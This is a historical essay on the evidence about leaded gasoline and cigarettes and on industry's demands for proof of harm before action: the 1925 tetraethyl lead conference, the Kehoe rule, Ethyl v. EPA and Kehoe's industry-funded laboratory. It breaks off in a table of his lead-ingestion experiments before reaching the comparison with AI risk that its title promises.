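# Industry appeals to scientific caution over lead and tobacco, and the comparison with AI risk warnings

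## What was known about leaded gasoline and cigarettes, and when

Leaded gasoline and cigarettes sold in enormous quantities through most of the twentieth century, and both kept killing people for decades after scientists first warned against them. The manufacturers, and some scientists and officials with no stake in the sales, held that nobody should alarm the public until research had proved harm. People now have a similar argument about how much evidence of risk from artificial intelligence should come before action, and some cite lead and tobacco as precedents. How good the precedents are depends on what people knew about each product and when.

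### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead (TEL), an oily lead compound, stopped engine knock, the rattle caused when part of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong time. Fuel containing TEL went on sale in 1923. Lead had long been known to be poisonous, but releasing it through car exhausts was new.

The first people to die from tetraethyl lead (TEL), the gasoline additive, were workers who made it. They died at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that 80% of the affected workers at Bayway had convulsions and five died. These deaths proved that concentrated TEL could kill, but did not show how diluted exhaust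 from leaded gasoline would affect people on the street.

In a speech to safety engineers on April 21, 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation" (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). A month later, at a federal conference on the additive's future, he explained why doctors would not raise the alarm. They recognized lead poisoning by stomach pain and a few other signs, but inhaled lead produced different symptoms, which he estimated 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would miss. Production of the additive, which had stopped briefly after the deaths, resumed, and by 1950 nearly all gasoline contained it.

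Henderson had a mechanism and a forecast but no measurements of lead in the general public. Nobody could have made good ones at the time because, as Mielke points out, no instrument before the 1940s could detect small enough amounts. The mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, could. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using one to date the Earth when he kept finding stray lead in his samples. Caltech recounts that, in tracing it, he found that snow from 7,000 feet up Mount Lassen, in northern California, held lead with the same mix of atomic weights as lead in the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles to the south. In 1965 Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

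Doctors usually measure lead exposure by the blood lead level, in micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood (µg/dL). Children typically show visible symptoms such as abdominal pain and clumsiness from about 60 µg/dL, and US health authorities once set their threshold for concern there, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts. In 1979 the physician Herbert Needleman measured lead in the teeth of schoolchildren who had no signs of poisoning. Those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse in class.

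The blood lead thresholds for intervention have since fallen a long way. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) gives the current threshold for children as 3.5 µg/dL in the United States and 5 µg/dL under World Health Organization guidelines, and puts the preindustrial level at 0.016 µg/dL. It estimates that at least half of the world's population in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead that would trigger action today. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* explains that the US threshold identifies the 2.5% of young American children with the most lead in their blood. Lead can still do harm below that threshold, and health agencies know of no safe level.

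The United States phased lead out of gasoline partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting to new cars in 1975 to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust. Mielke treats this as the reason for the change, while Angrand and colleagues give equal weight to the discovery that exhaust was poisoning large numbers of children. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a rapid reduction in lead from January 1986, and the US ban was complete in 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded car fuel in 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

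Removing lead from gasoline lowered blood lead levels greatly and quickly. Between 1976 and 1980, more than 99% of American children aged one to five had levels above 5 µg/dL; by 2013–2014, according to *Testing Homes for Potential Sources of Lead Exposure*, 0.6% did. Bans on lead in house paint and an end to lead solder in food cans account for some of that decline. But Angrand and colleagues, who gathered studies from every inhabited continent, found that in every country they examined, average blood lead fell as lead was removed from gasoline.

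### Cigarettes

Before 1900, a doctor might see few cases of lung cancer in a whole career. Cigarettes were also a minor product until machines replaced hand-rolling. A machine that James Bonsack patented in 1880 could make 120,000 cigarettes in ten hours (Jha, 2020, *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*). Smoking then increased, and lung cancer increased after a long delay.

*Epidemiological science and cancer control* traces early suspicion of a link between tobacco and lung cancer to Herman Rothmann, a medical student who connected the disease with tobacco dust in 1898, and Isaac Adler, whose 1912 book on lung cancer listed tobacco and alcohol as possible causes. These were guesses, and in the 1920s doctors also proposed air pollution, the poison gas of the First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 as causes.

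To choose among such guesses, researchers used case-control studies. They found people who already had a disease (the cases) and comparable people who did not (the controls), and asked both groups about their past. German researchers used this method to study smoking and lung cancer from the 1930s. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a larger study in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published one in the United States. In both, the lung cancer patients were much more likely to have smoked than the controls. The method is fast and cheap, but it depends on the memories of sick people and on a sensible choice of controls.

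A cohort study avoids the first problem by recording the habits of people who are still healthy, then following them to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors in the early 1950s, and researchers followed them for 50 years. E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran similar studies in the United States. Researchers usually express the result of a cohort study as a relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so 1 means no difference. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* (Golemis, Scheet and colleagues, 2018) reports a relative risk of about 40 for death from lung cancer among people who smoked 35 cigarettes a day, and dates scientific acceptance of the link to 1954.

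In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger published laboratory evidence as well. They had painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the shaved backs of mice, and tumors grew. A mouse's back is a poor model of a human lung, but the experiment showed that something in the smoke could cause cancer, which no survey of patients could show. The tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with a national newspaper advertisement.

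The serious scientific objection was that a confounder, a third factor associated with both smoking and lung cancer, might make smoking look like the cause. Smokers might, for example, have lived in dirtier cities, or inherited both a taste for tobacco and weak lungs. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking were harmless and smokers got lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, the hidden factor responsible would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers. A factor that conspicuous would be hard to overlook, yet "no such agent has been found or suggested", according to a passage quoted in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer*.

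In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, issued a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the evidence behind it. In seven cohort studies combined, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers, with single studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2. Another 25 case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 5.43, which approximates the relative risk when a disease is rare. Their individual results ranged from 0.8, which on its face favors smoking, to 35.4. The Surgeon General's committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. Those studies compared tobacco workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population. People fit enough to hold a job tend to outlive the general population, so the comparison could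 hide the harm from smoking, and the company had not recorded which workers smoked.

*Maintaining momentum* (Casazza, Wickland and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Congress passed a labeling law in 1965. From January 1966, American cigarette packs carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", although the government's own report had described the hazard without the word "may" two years earlier. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio.

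### How much harm each product did

Researchers use relative risk to estimate how many deaths an exposure causes. If exposed people die at *R* times the rate of otherwise similar unexposed people, the exposure explains (*R* − 1)/*R* of their deaths. Jha finds that smokers aged 30 to 69 die at about three times the rate of non-smokers with similar drinking habits, weight and education, so two-thirds of these smokers' deaths would not have happened at non-smokers' rates. He estimates that such excess deaths totalled about 41 million in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020, and calls the figure conservative. That is roughly one death per million cigarettes smoked in the United States and Canada, and 1.3 in Britain. Three people who each smoke a pack a day for 46 years smoke about a million cigarettes in total.

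Deaths from lead are much harder to count, and the published totals differ widely:

| Estimate | Year covered | Deaths worldwide | Ways lead harms the heart that it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), earlier | 2019 | 850,000 | High blood pressure only |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | 2019 | 5.5 million | Also hardened arteries and other damage |
| IHME, later | 2023 | 3.5 million | Also damage to blood vessels and plaque in arteries |

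According to the public radio station WYSO (2023), Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana challenged the earlier method used by IHME, a research institute at the University of Washington. They thought blood pressure accounted for only a small part of the damage from lead, and they extended a model based on US data to the whole world. Pure Earth's *Summary of Findings* (2023) puts 90–95% of the resulting deaths in low- and middle-income countries. IHME has since moved considerably closer to Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate, and WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) uses IHME's new figure.

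That figure is based on data from more than 42,000 American adults and on lead in bone, which builds up over a lifetime, while lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports that people with 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone had a 16% higher risk of dying from heart disease than they would have had at preindustrial levels. At 25 micrograms, the risk was 41% higher. By the formula above, lead would explain about 14% of heart deaths in the first group and 29% in the second.

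Cornfield's argument is weaker for lead, because a hidden factor only slightly more common among people with more lead could produce a relative risk of 1.16. Poverty, smoking and other pollutants are all candidates, and researchers adjust for the ones they can measure. A working group of the European Society of Hypertension, in *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, objects that heart risks and pollutants cluster in the same people, which makes it unreliable to assign deaths to one factor at a time. The claim that lead damages the heart is well supported, but how many millions of deaths it causes is not settled. The totals also include lead from paint, battery recycling, water pipes and cookware, so none of them isolates gasoline, although past gasoline use explains much of the long-term burden.

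The best-known estimate of lead's damage to children's minds comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of people alive in the United States in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. They began with blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead levels back to 1940 from gasoline sales, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted each year's children into seven bands by blood lead level, assigned each band an IQ loss from a pooled analysis of children in several countries, and multiplied that loss by the number of people in the band.

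The losses were largest for Americans born between 1966 and 1970, at 5.9 IQ points on average. Blood lead levels for those children were calculated, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. The pattern is more certain, because surveys in the late 1970s found high levels in nearly every child tested. The total of 824 million points covers childhood lead from every source, though later writers sometimes attribute it all to gasoline, which was the largest source for most of the period.

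Half a century passed between Henderson's speech and the first cars built for unleaded fuel, and the children whom leaded gasoline harmed most were born more than forty years after the speech. The first warning appeared on cigarette packs sixteen years after the case-control studies of 1950, and American sales per adult did not peak until 1963. Some of this delay was not deliberate. Chemists could not measure traces of lead in 1925, and lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after people start smoking, which hid the connection from smokers and doctors. But throughout this time people were also deciding what to sell, what to study and what to tell the public.

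## Requiring proof of harm before acting: the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline returned to the market after a one-day meeting in Washington and a seven-month study. On May 5, 1925, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, stopped distributing tetraethyl lead. Drivers had already bought about 300 million gallons of gasoline containing it. On May 20, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened a conference on the dangers of making, selling and burning the fuel. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls the suspension a masterful public relations exercise, though it did keep most of the fuel off the market during the debate.

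The official record, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), lists delegates from the companies, universities, city and state health departments, the military and the labor movement. Cumming told them that the conference was not a legal hearing. No federal law let his service stop interstate shipments of TEL, even if the conference found it harmful. Henderson, the Yale physiologist, replied that the government already had such authority over food, and asked for a law covering other products. Without such a law, the federal government could do little more than investigate and advise.

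### Who had the evidence

Shortly before the fuel went on sale, Cumming asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley answered that the companies had considered it very seriously, but nobody had collected experimental data.

By May 1925, most of the available data came from the companies or from research they supported. The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so the federal Bureau of Mines carried one out in cooperation with the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. A medical committee representing DuPont, General Motors and Standard Oil hired a Columbia University researcher, Frederick Flinn, to do further animal experiments. One of the committee's three members was Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before to investigate the poisonings at its Dayton plant. On May 2, The World, a New York newspaper,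 reported that critics thought the manufacturers could influence the Bureau's tests.

The Bureau exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to exhaust from ordinary leaded gasoline 188 times over about eight months. It found no symptoms and no lead stored in their bodies. When it used five times the normal amount of additive, some animals stored lead, and after six months the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5% lead. Henderson thought this dust was a fair indication of what would collect in garages.

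Kehoe reported no signs of lead poisoning in 30 mechanics, drivers and gasoline handlers, most of whom had worked around the fuel for at least two years. But ten workers from a city where nobody sold leaded gasoline had about as much lead in their urine and feces as ten of the exposed men. His untreated guinea pigs also contained nearly as much lead as the ones whose skin he had wetted with leaded gasoline. He blamed dust from returned cans of concentrated additive stored in the same room. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, said the human results would have to be disregarded, since lead was unusual in people with no known exposure. Kehoe himself told the conference that his data were not conclusive.

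Even with perfect measurements, studying 30 healthy men would have shown little about the fuel's safety. If the fuel poisoned one exposed man in ten, the chance of finding no case among 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. A clean result would therefore be evidence against rates above one in ten, but a study that small would usually miss a rate of one in a hundred. With millions of drivers and pedestrians exposed, that rate would mean tens of thousands of poisonings.

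Some of the evidence came from surveys independent of the companies. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrated additive for more than 11 months on average. Nine had been ill at some point, and only one had blamed the gasoline, a claim he dropped on further questioning. Ohio's city health officers also reported no cases. These surveys were reassuring about sudden poisoning, but interviews could not detect lead that was slowly building up in people who felt well.

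### Factory poisoning and street exhaust

The companies had a good answer to the deaths among their workers. DuPont's representative said that one of its plants had made about 1.75 million pounds without a serious mishap since its last death, in July 1924. Kehoe described new ventilation, automatic machinery, masks and frequent medical examinations at Dayton. Even so, 18 of roughly 100 men there had shown some symptoms since August. Edsall called that a high rate for any lead trade. But an employer can redesign a plant and move sick men to other jobs, and Edsall accepted that good management could make the work reasonably safe.

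Nobody could do the same for a street. Edsall compared motorists and garage hands to house painters, who worked separately and without supervision. Years of instructions and warnings had done little to protect painters, and governments were beginning to remove lead from the paint instead. Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist in lead poisoning, thought exhaust was by far the greater problem. He calculated that if all 15 billion gallons of gasoline that Americans were expected to burn in a year contained TEL, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country. His figure is consistent with about three grams of lead per gallon. According to Nriagu, the additive used more than 270,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1970s.

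Henderson tried to estimate how much lead people would inhale from car exhaust. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000 of air. Because the exhaust contained both carbon monoxide and lead, he could calculate how much lead should accompany the carbon monoxide. By his estimate, a man on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority on poisons held that a milligram a day would almost certainly make a person ill eventually.

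Henderson assumed that all the lead left the engine and stayed in the air, though he said that lead sticking in the muffler would reduce his figure. The Bureau of Mines had found only about 28% of the theoretical amount floating in the air of its chamber. Applying that percentage lowers the daily dose to about 0.14 milligrams, which justified further investigation but did not prove that pedestrians would fall ill.

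Nriagu argues that Kehoe and the companies needed to keep the factory problem separate from the street problem, because they could solve the first, while the second might lead to a ban. The critics also separated the two, and they were right to, because safer factories were real progress but didn't show what exhaust would do to a city over thirty years.

Francis Patterson, formerly Pennsylvania's chief of industrial hygiene, made a serious argument for treating TEL like any other use of lead. He pointed out that the country already tolerated lead in batteries and paint, and said that anyone who wanted to ban one such poison should want to ban them all. The comparison is flawed because a battery keeps most of its lead inside a case, whereas a car burning leaded gasoline releases its lead into the air.

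### Two opposite rules

Kehoe answered Henderson by promising, on the company's behalf, that if anyone showed an actual hazard from handling the fuel or from its exhaust, "distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment". He said that a material so useful for saving fuel should be judged on facts and could not be discarded on the basis of opinions. The position that sales continue until someone shows an actual hazard is now known as the Kehoe rule.

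Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, made the same case near the end of the day. He called TEL an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50% further, when the government was worried about running out of oil. He said that abandoning it "merely because of our fears" would be an unheard-of blunder, and that only "proofs of the facts" should stop its development.

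M. deM. Touart, a hospital director who had examined 39 patients with signs of TEL poisoning, proposed the reverse. He said the fuel was under suspicion and perhaps sellers should keep it from the public "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Nriagu calls this a weak and ineffectual counterargument, but Aub also wanted proof that the exhaust was not poisonous before sales resumed. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, wanted the same rule for every potentially dangerous new chemical sold to the public.

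Kehoe and Touart disagreed about the burden of proof, meaning which side had to produce the evidence. The side that bears it loses for as long as the question is unresolved. In May 1925 the question of whether leaded gasoline was harmful was far from settled, so the choice of which side had to prove its case mattered more than anything in the animal studies.

Emerson also said that health officials could not justify acting until laboratory and clinical findings were reasonably conclusive and in agreement. One can consistently believe that a company should test a product before selling it and that a government should have good evidence before banning it. But the two principles conflict when a product is already in use and nobody has tested it properly, which is why the critics did not simply win the argument. Detroit's health commissioner, Henry Vaughan, admitted to "wobbling" from one side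 to the other.

The country would lose less by waiting if something other than TEL could stop engine knock. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial poisons, refused to believe that TEL was the only answer. She reminded the conference that British aircraft makers had used a toxic solvent during the First World War, and that after 12 deaths British chemists found a substitute while the war was still going on. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, had told the meeting that morning that alcohols and benzol, a fuel made from coal, also allowed high compression without knock. His case for TEL was that a tiny, cheap quantity prevented knock in ordinary gasoline. *Ethyl lead gas history* goes further and says executives falsely claimed there was no alternative.

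### The committee's answer

The conference did not adopt Kehoe's rule that day, and for the time being the critics got most of what they wanted. It passed a resolution asking Cumming to appoint seven experts to report on the public health hazard, if possible by January 1. The resolution called for only public money to fund the work, and it endorsed the company's temporary halt to sales.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study. With only about half a year available, the investigators looked for people who had already been exposed, and found them in southwestern Ohio, where leaded gasoline had been on sale longest and some was still in use. They examined 252 men:

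| Group | Used or handled leaded gasoline | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 77 | 36 |
| Garage workers and gasoline handlers | 57 | 21 |
| Men in trades with a known lead hazard | – | 61 |

The last group served as a check on the method. If the examinations could not find signs of lead in men who worked with it every day, a clean result among drivers would mean nothing. The design was much better than Kehoe's, but the study included no women or children, and the fuel had been on sale for less than three years.

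The committee signed its report on January 17, 1926, and two days later a second conference adopted it unanimously. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline at present, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. In a passage Nriagu quotes at length, it also warned that if use became widespread, conditions might become very different from those in the study, and more hazardous. The men studied had stored slight amounts of lead, and longer experience might show that even this could eventually poison susceptible people or cause less obvious chronic disease. The committee wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". In its closing lines, which the Public Health Service printed with the rest of the report, it asked for government money to continue the investigation under the Surgeon General.

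This seems a fair reading of the evidence the committee had. A study of a few hundred men over a short period could not show that the fuel was safe, and the committee did not claim that it was. Nriagu reports that the outcome was nevertheless widely presented to the public as showing that the fuel was safe. Sales resumed in June 1926.

The government never paid for the follow-up research. According to Nriagu, the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, the industry most concerned should continue the studies at its own expense. But the committee had asked for more research because its members feared a danger that would not be immediate. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) open *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use of Ethyl Gasoline* with a reference to the committee's call for further investigation.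 Kehoe's industry-financed laboratory took over the task, and Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that industry supplied virtually all the money for American lead research over the next fifty years.

### Who loses under each rule

Alan Loeb, who has written two historical studies of the Kehoe rule, asked what would happen under it in each of two cases. Nriagu sets out the argument. If lead from exhaust turned out to be harmless, the rule would look wise, and the company would have sold its product without interruption. If it turned out to be harmful, proving so would take a long time, and the company would sell its product until then. "Both possible outcomes accommodated Ethyl", Loeb wrote. The same exercise works for Touart's rule:

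| | Exhaust lead is harmless | Exhaust lead is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Kehoe: sell until someone proves harm** | Nobody loses | The public loses its health until someone proves harm; the company keeps the revenue |
| **Touart: withhold until someone proves safety** | The company loses sales, and drivers lose cheaper fuel or better engines, until someone proves safety | The company loses sales; the public avoids the harm |

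Loeb's analysis leaves out a public benefit of TEL, which gave drivers better performance from ordinary fuel. Any fair comparison should include that benefit. But the people who benefited were not the same as those who bore the risk. A child living beside a busy road breathed the lead whether or not the family owned a car.

The table also shows why the length of the delay matters. Under Kehoe's rule the company profited from every year the question stayed open, and it was about to become the main sponsor of research on it. The promise did not define an actual hazard or specify who would decide whether one existed, and no one could enforce it. Nriagu, following Loeb, concludes that it gave the public no more protection than the ordinary law of nuisance, which already let people sue over harm from a neighbor's activities.

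Edsall told the conference that he could think of only one way to find out how serious the hazard was, which was to carefully observe a very large number of people living where the fuel was in general use. The proof that Kehoe asked for could therefore come only from exposing the public. Touart's rule had the same problem, because nobody could conclusively show that the fuel was safe in general use without putting it into general use.

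### Why nobody can prove safety

The lead industry used this last point. In a 1975 book on lead that Nriagu quotes, J. F. Cole answered critics who wanted the industry to prove leaded gasoline safe. He wrote that the critics had not defined "proof", and that nobody can ever be absolutely certain that a substance has no ill effects, recognized or unrecognized. He argued that society "would suffer immeasurably" if it restricted everything about which it was ignorant.

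Cole was right about the logic. A study can show that any effect is probably smaller than some amount, but not that it is zero. Someone can always propose a rarer disease, a more sensitive group of people or a longer delay. Taken literally, Touart's demand for conclusive proof would keep almost any new product off the market, including whatever replaced TEL. Opponents of the later lead restrictions argued that the compounds replacing lead might cause cancer.

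His conclusion does not follow, because a government can require some evidence of safety without requiring proof of absolute safety. In 1926, for example, it would have been feasible to require regular examinations of traffic policemen and of families on busy streets. Publicly funded scientists could have interpreted the results, and the government could have let sales grow only as those results came in. The committee's request for continued research was a partial step in this direction.

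The argument from uncertainty also applies to claims of safety, because a determined critic can find a gap in any study that shows safety as easily as in one that shows harm. Cole conceded that where measurement techniques were inadequate, "we are ignorant of the effects of lead". But he treated that ignorance as a reason for more research and against strict limits, so in practice it always favored continued sales.

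### How the United States abandoned the rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created the same year, power over fuel additives. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, recall drafting the lead rule as junior employees. In February 1972 the EPA proposed limits, reasoning that the Act allowed prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm.

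The EPA based its proposal on the argument that lead began to disturb the production of heme, the iron-containing part of hemoglobin, at blood levels above 40 micrograms per deciliter, and that city air with more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter helped push people over that level. Critics attacked the equation connecting lead in air to lead in blood, and independent scientists agreed that it was weak. It ignored the lead that children swallowed in dirt and dust.

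The EPA asked the scientific community seven questions and rebuilt its case around dust. Soil near busy roads contained more lead, and children who lived with contaminated dirt and dust had more lead in their blood. The agency left out Clair Patterson's studies, partly because it could not translate them into a limit for gasoline, and partly because it feared that a successful court challenge to them would overturn the whole rule.

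Some of the resistance came from people with no commercial interest in leaded gasoline. Many public health specialists believed that peeling paint was the main danger to children, and worried that a campaign against leaded gasoline would divert money from dealing with paint. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. After an environmental group sued, a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and in December 1973 the agency issued its rule, which was meant to cut lead emissions by 60–65% from 1971 levels by 1980.

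Ethyl and other manufacturers challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Act allowed the EPA to restrict an additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the companies read this as requiring proof of actual harm. In January 1975 a three-judge panel set the rule aside. The full court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976.

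Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that to endanger people means "something less than actual harm". A law against dangers is meant to prevent injuries, so an agency that had to wait for the injuries could not carry it out. The more severe the harm, the less likely it has to be to count as a danger. The EPA could draw a conclusion from many incomplete studies that pointed the same way, even if no single study proved the case, but it could not act on a guess. Lead from exhaust did not have to be dangerous on its own, as long as it added significantly to the lead people were already getting from food, water and paint.

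Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented. He thought the EPA had failed to show that lead from exhaust, as distinct from lead from other sources, was doing significant harm. He also thought that only past harm could convincingly prove future harm. This demand was more reasonable in 1976 than in 1925, because leaded gasoline had been on sale for half a century and any victims ought to have appeared by then. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and in 1977 Congress settled the matter by rewriting the Act to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

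Wilkey's test had a practical flaw that became clear only later. To detect the effects of a small amount of lead, researchers need to compare children who have it with children who have less. Bridbord and Hanson point out that in the early 1970s virtually every American child had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in the blood, so nobody could have identified the effects of lower levels until the country began taking lead out of gasoline.

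## Paying for the research and defining a normal level of lead

The lack of a comparison group unexposed to lead had misled doctors long before the 1970s. For about forty years, most American data on lead in people's bodies came from one laboratory in Cincinnati. The makers of leaded gasoline funded the laboratory, and its director taught that a certain amount of lead in the body was normal.

### The Kettering Laboratory

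Robert Kehoe was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation from 1925 until the end of 1958. From 1930 until he retired in 1965, he also directed the University of Cincinnati's Kettering Laboratory, which Charles Kettering had opened with support from Ethyl, DuPont and others. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped the laboratory and financed most of Kehoe's research. It also paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university.

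In testimony to a subcommittee, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966), Kehoe openly acknowledged that manufacturers and distributors of lead antiknock compounds had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general environment. He added that the university's agreements with the companies preserved its public responsibilities. In a letter to the university's president, which Nriagu quotes, he called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject" and said its conclusions influenced health officials in the United States and abroad.

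This dominance arose partly because the work was slow and expensive. Kehoe's experiments on volunteers lasted for years. Measuring traces of lead required a specially designed laboratory, because dust, glassware and chemicals added lead to the samples. The federal government had declined to pay for such work in 1926, and few others had a reason to. In the 1960s, even the government worked with Kehoe's laboratory when it surveyed lead in the air of Cincinnati, Los Angeles and Philadelphia and in the blood of people there.

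At a Public Health Service symposium in December 1965, the physician Harry Heimann called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group in one place to do all the work in a field. He praised the experiments and wanted other laboratories to repeat and extend them. When a senator read him these remarks, Kehoe said that somebody might repeat part of the work ("It will be confirmed, I can assure you"), but he argued against repeating the experiments because they cost so much. He added that British and Swiss investigators had checked his methods and that the Swiss had obtained the same results. This was good evidence that his chemistry was reproducible but weaker evidence for his conclusions, because a second team that uses the same methods on the same kind of "unexposed" people will repeat any mistake in the study design.

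### What counted as normal

Kehoe (1961) set out his case in three lectures, *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*. He counted people as normal if they were not definitely ill and their contact with lead seemed incidental rather than occupational. He then measured the lead in their food, blood and urine, and treated the typical range as the norm. This is an acceptable way to describe a population, but it cannot show whether the population is contaminated, because if everyone's blood lead doubled, the normal level would double too.

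Kehoe knew that solder, paint, insecticides and car exhaust all added lead to the environment, but he thought the change was modest. He wrote that American food and drink contained "but little more lead than that which occurs naturally in them". He said the amount of lead in the air before modern industry was a matter for speculation, but he saw little reason to doubt that it was "roughly comparable to the present", if somewhat lower. To support such claims, he needed to find people, or at least places, that industrial lead had not reached.

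Kehoe's first comparison group was workers at General Motors' plant in Dayton who did not handle TEL. Needleman recounts that Kehoe found lead in their blood and concluded that lead was a normal constituent of the human body. But they worked in the same plant as the men who did handle TEL. When critics objected, Kehoe traveled to a farming village outside Mexico City, where he measured lead in the villagers and in their soil, food, water and dishes. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, and he took this as confirmation of his conclusion.

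The villagers cooked and ate from pottery with a lead glaze. Needleman writes that Kehoe offhandedly dismissed this problem. That is a little unfair, because Kehoe analyzed the pottery and described it in his original report. He argued that years of slow heat and animal fat had sealed the glaze, so it released hardly any lead. He may have been right about the pots, but the villagers were still a poor baseline. Kehoe later put their average blood lead at 0.02 milligrams per 100 grams, or roughly 20 µg/dL, compared with about 30 µg/dL for his American volunteers. If Chen and colleagues' preindustrial estimate of 0.016 µg/dL is roughly correct, the villagers had around a thousand times the natural level.

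Kehoe's instruments could not have detected lower levels of lead in seawater than the ones he reported. His table of natural waters lists the Caribbean and the Pacific at 0.02 milligrams of lead per liter, with a note that this was the smallest amount the method could then detect.

A contaminated control group can hide an illness as well as a difference in lead levels. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 develop some illness without any lead, and each µg/dL of lead in the blood adds one case per 1,000. A researcher compares 1,000 city drivers with 1,000 villagers:

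| Group | Blood lead (µg/dL) | Cases per 1,000 | Drivers' relative risk compared with this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| City drivers | 30 | 50 | – |
| Villagers, used as controls | 20 | 40 | 1.25 |
| People with almost no lead | 0 | 20 | 2.5 |

Lead causes 30 of the drivers' 50 cases, but the study finds only 10 more cases among the drivers than among the villagers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a quarter of such studies, so even a researcher who measured everything correctly would probably report no significant effect. With controls who had not been exposed to lead, the gap would be 30 cases, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand studies.

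### The volunteers who swallowed lead

Kehoe's most original work was a series of balance experiments, which compared the lead entering a person's body with the lead leaving it. Volunteers collected a duplicate of everything they ate and drank, along with all their urine and feces, and the laboratory analyzed each day's samples. On average, ten healthy adults on ordinary diets consumed 0.21 milligrams of lead a day in food and drink, and excreted 0.22 milligrams in feces and about 0.03 in urine. Kehoe attributed the small excess in output to lead they had inhaled.

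He then had some volunteers swallow extra lead, dissolved in water, with each meal:

| Volunteer | Extra lead per day | Days | Total lead swallowed, including food and drink | Lead that stayed in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.R. | 1 mg | 1,456 | 1,971 mg | 118 mg (6.0%) |
| E.B. | 2 mg | 684 | 1,419 mg | 110 mg (7.8%) |

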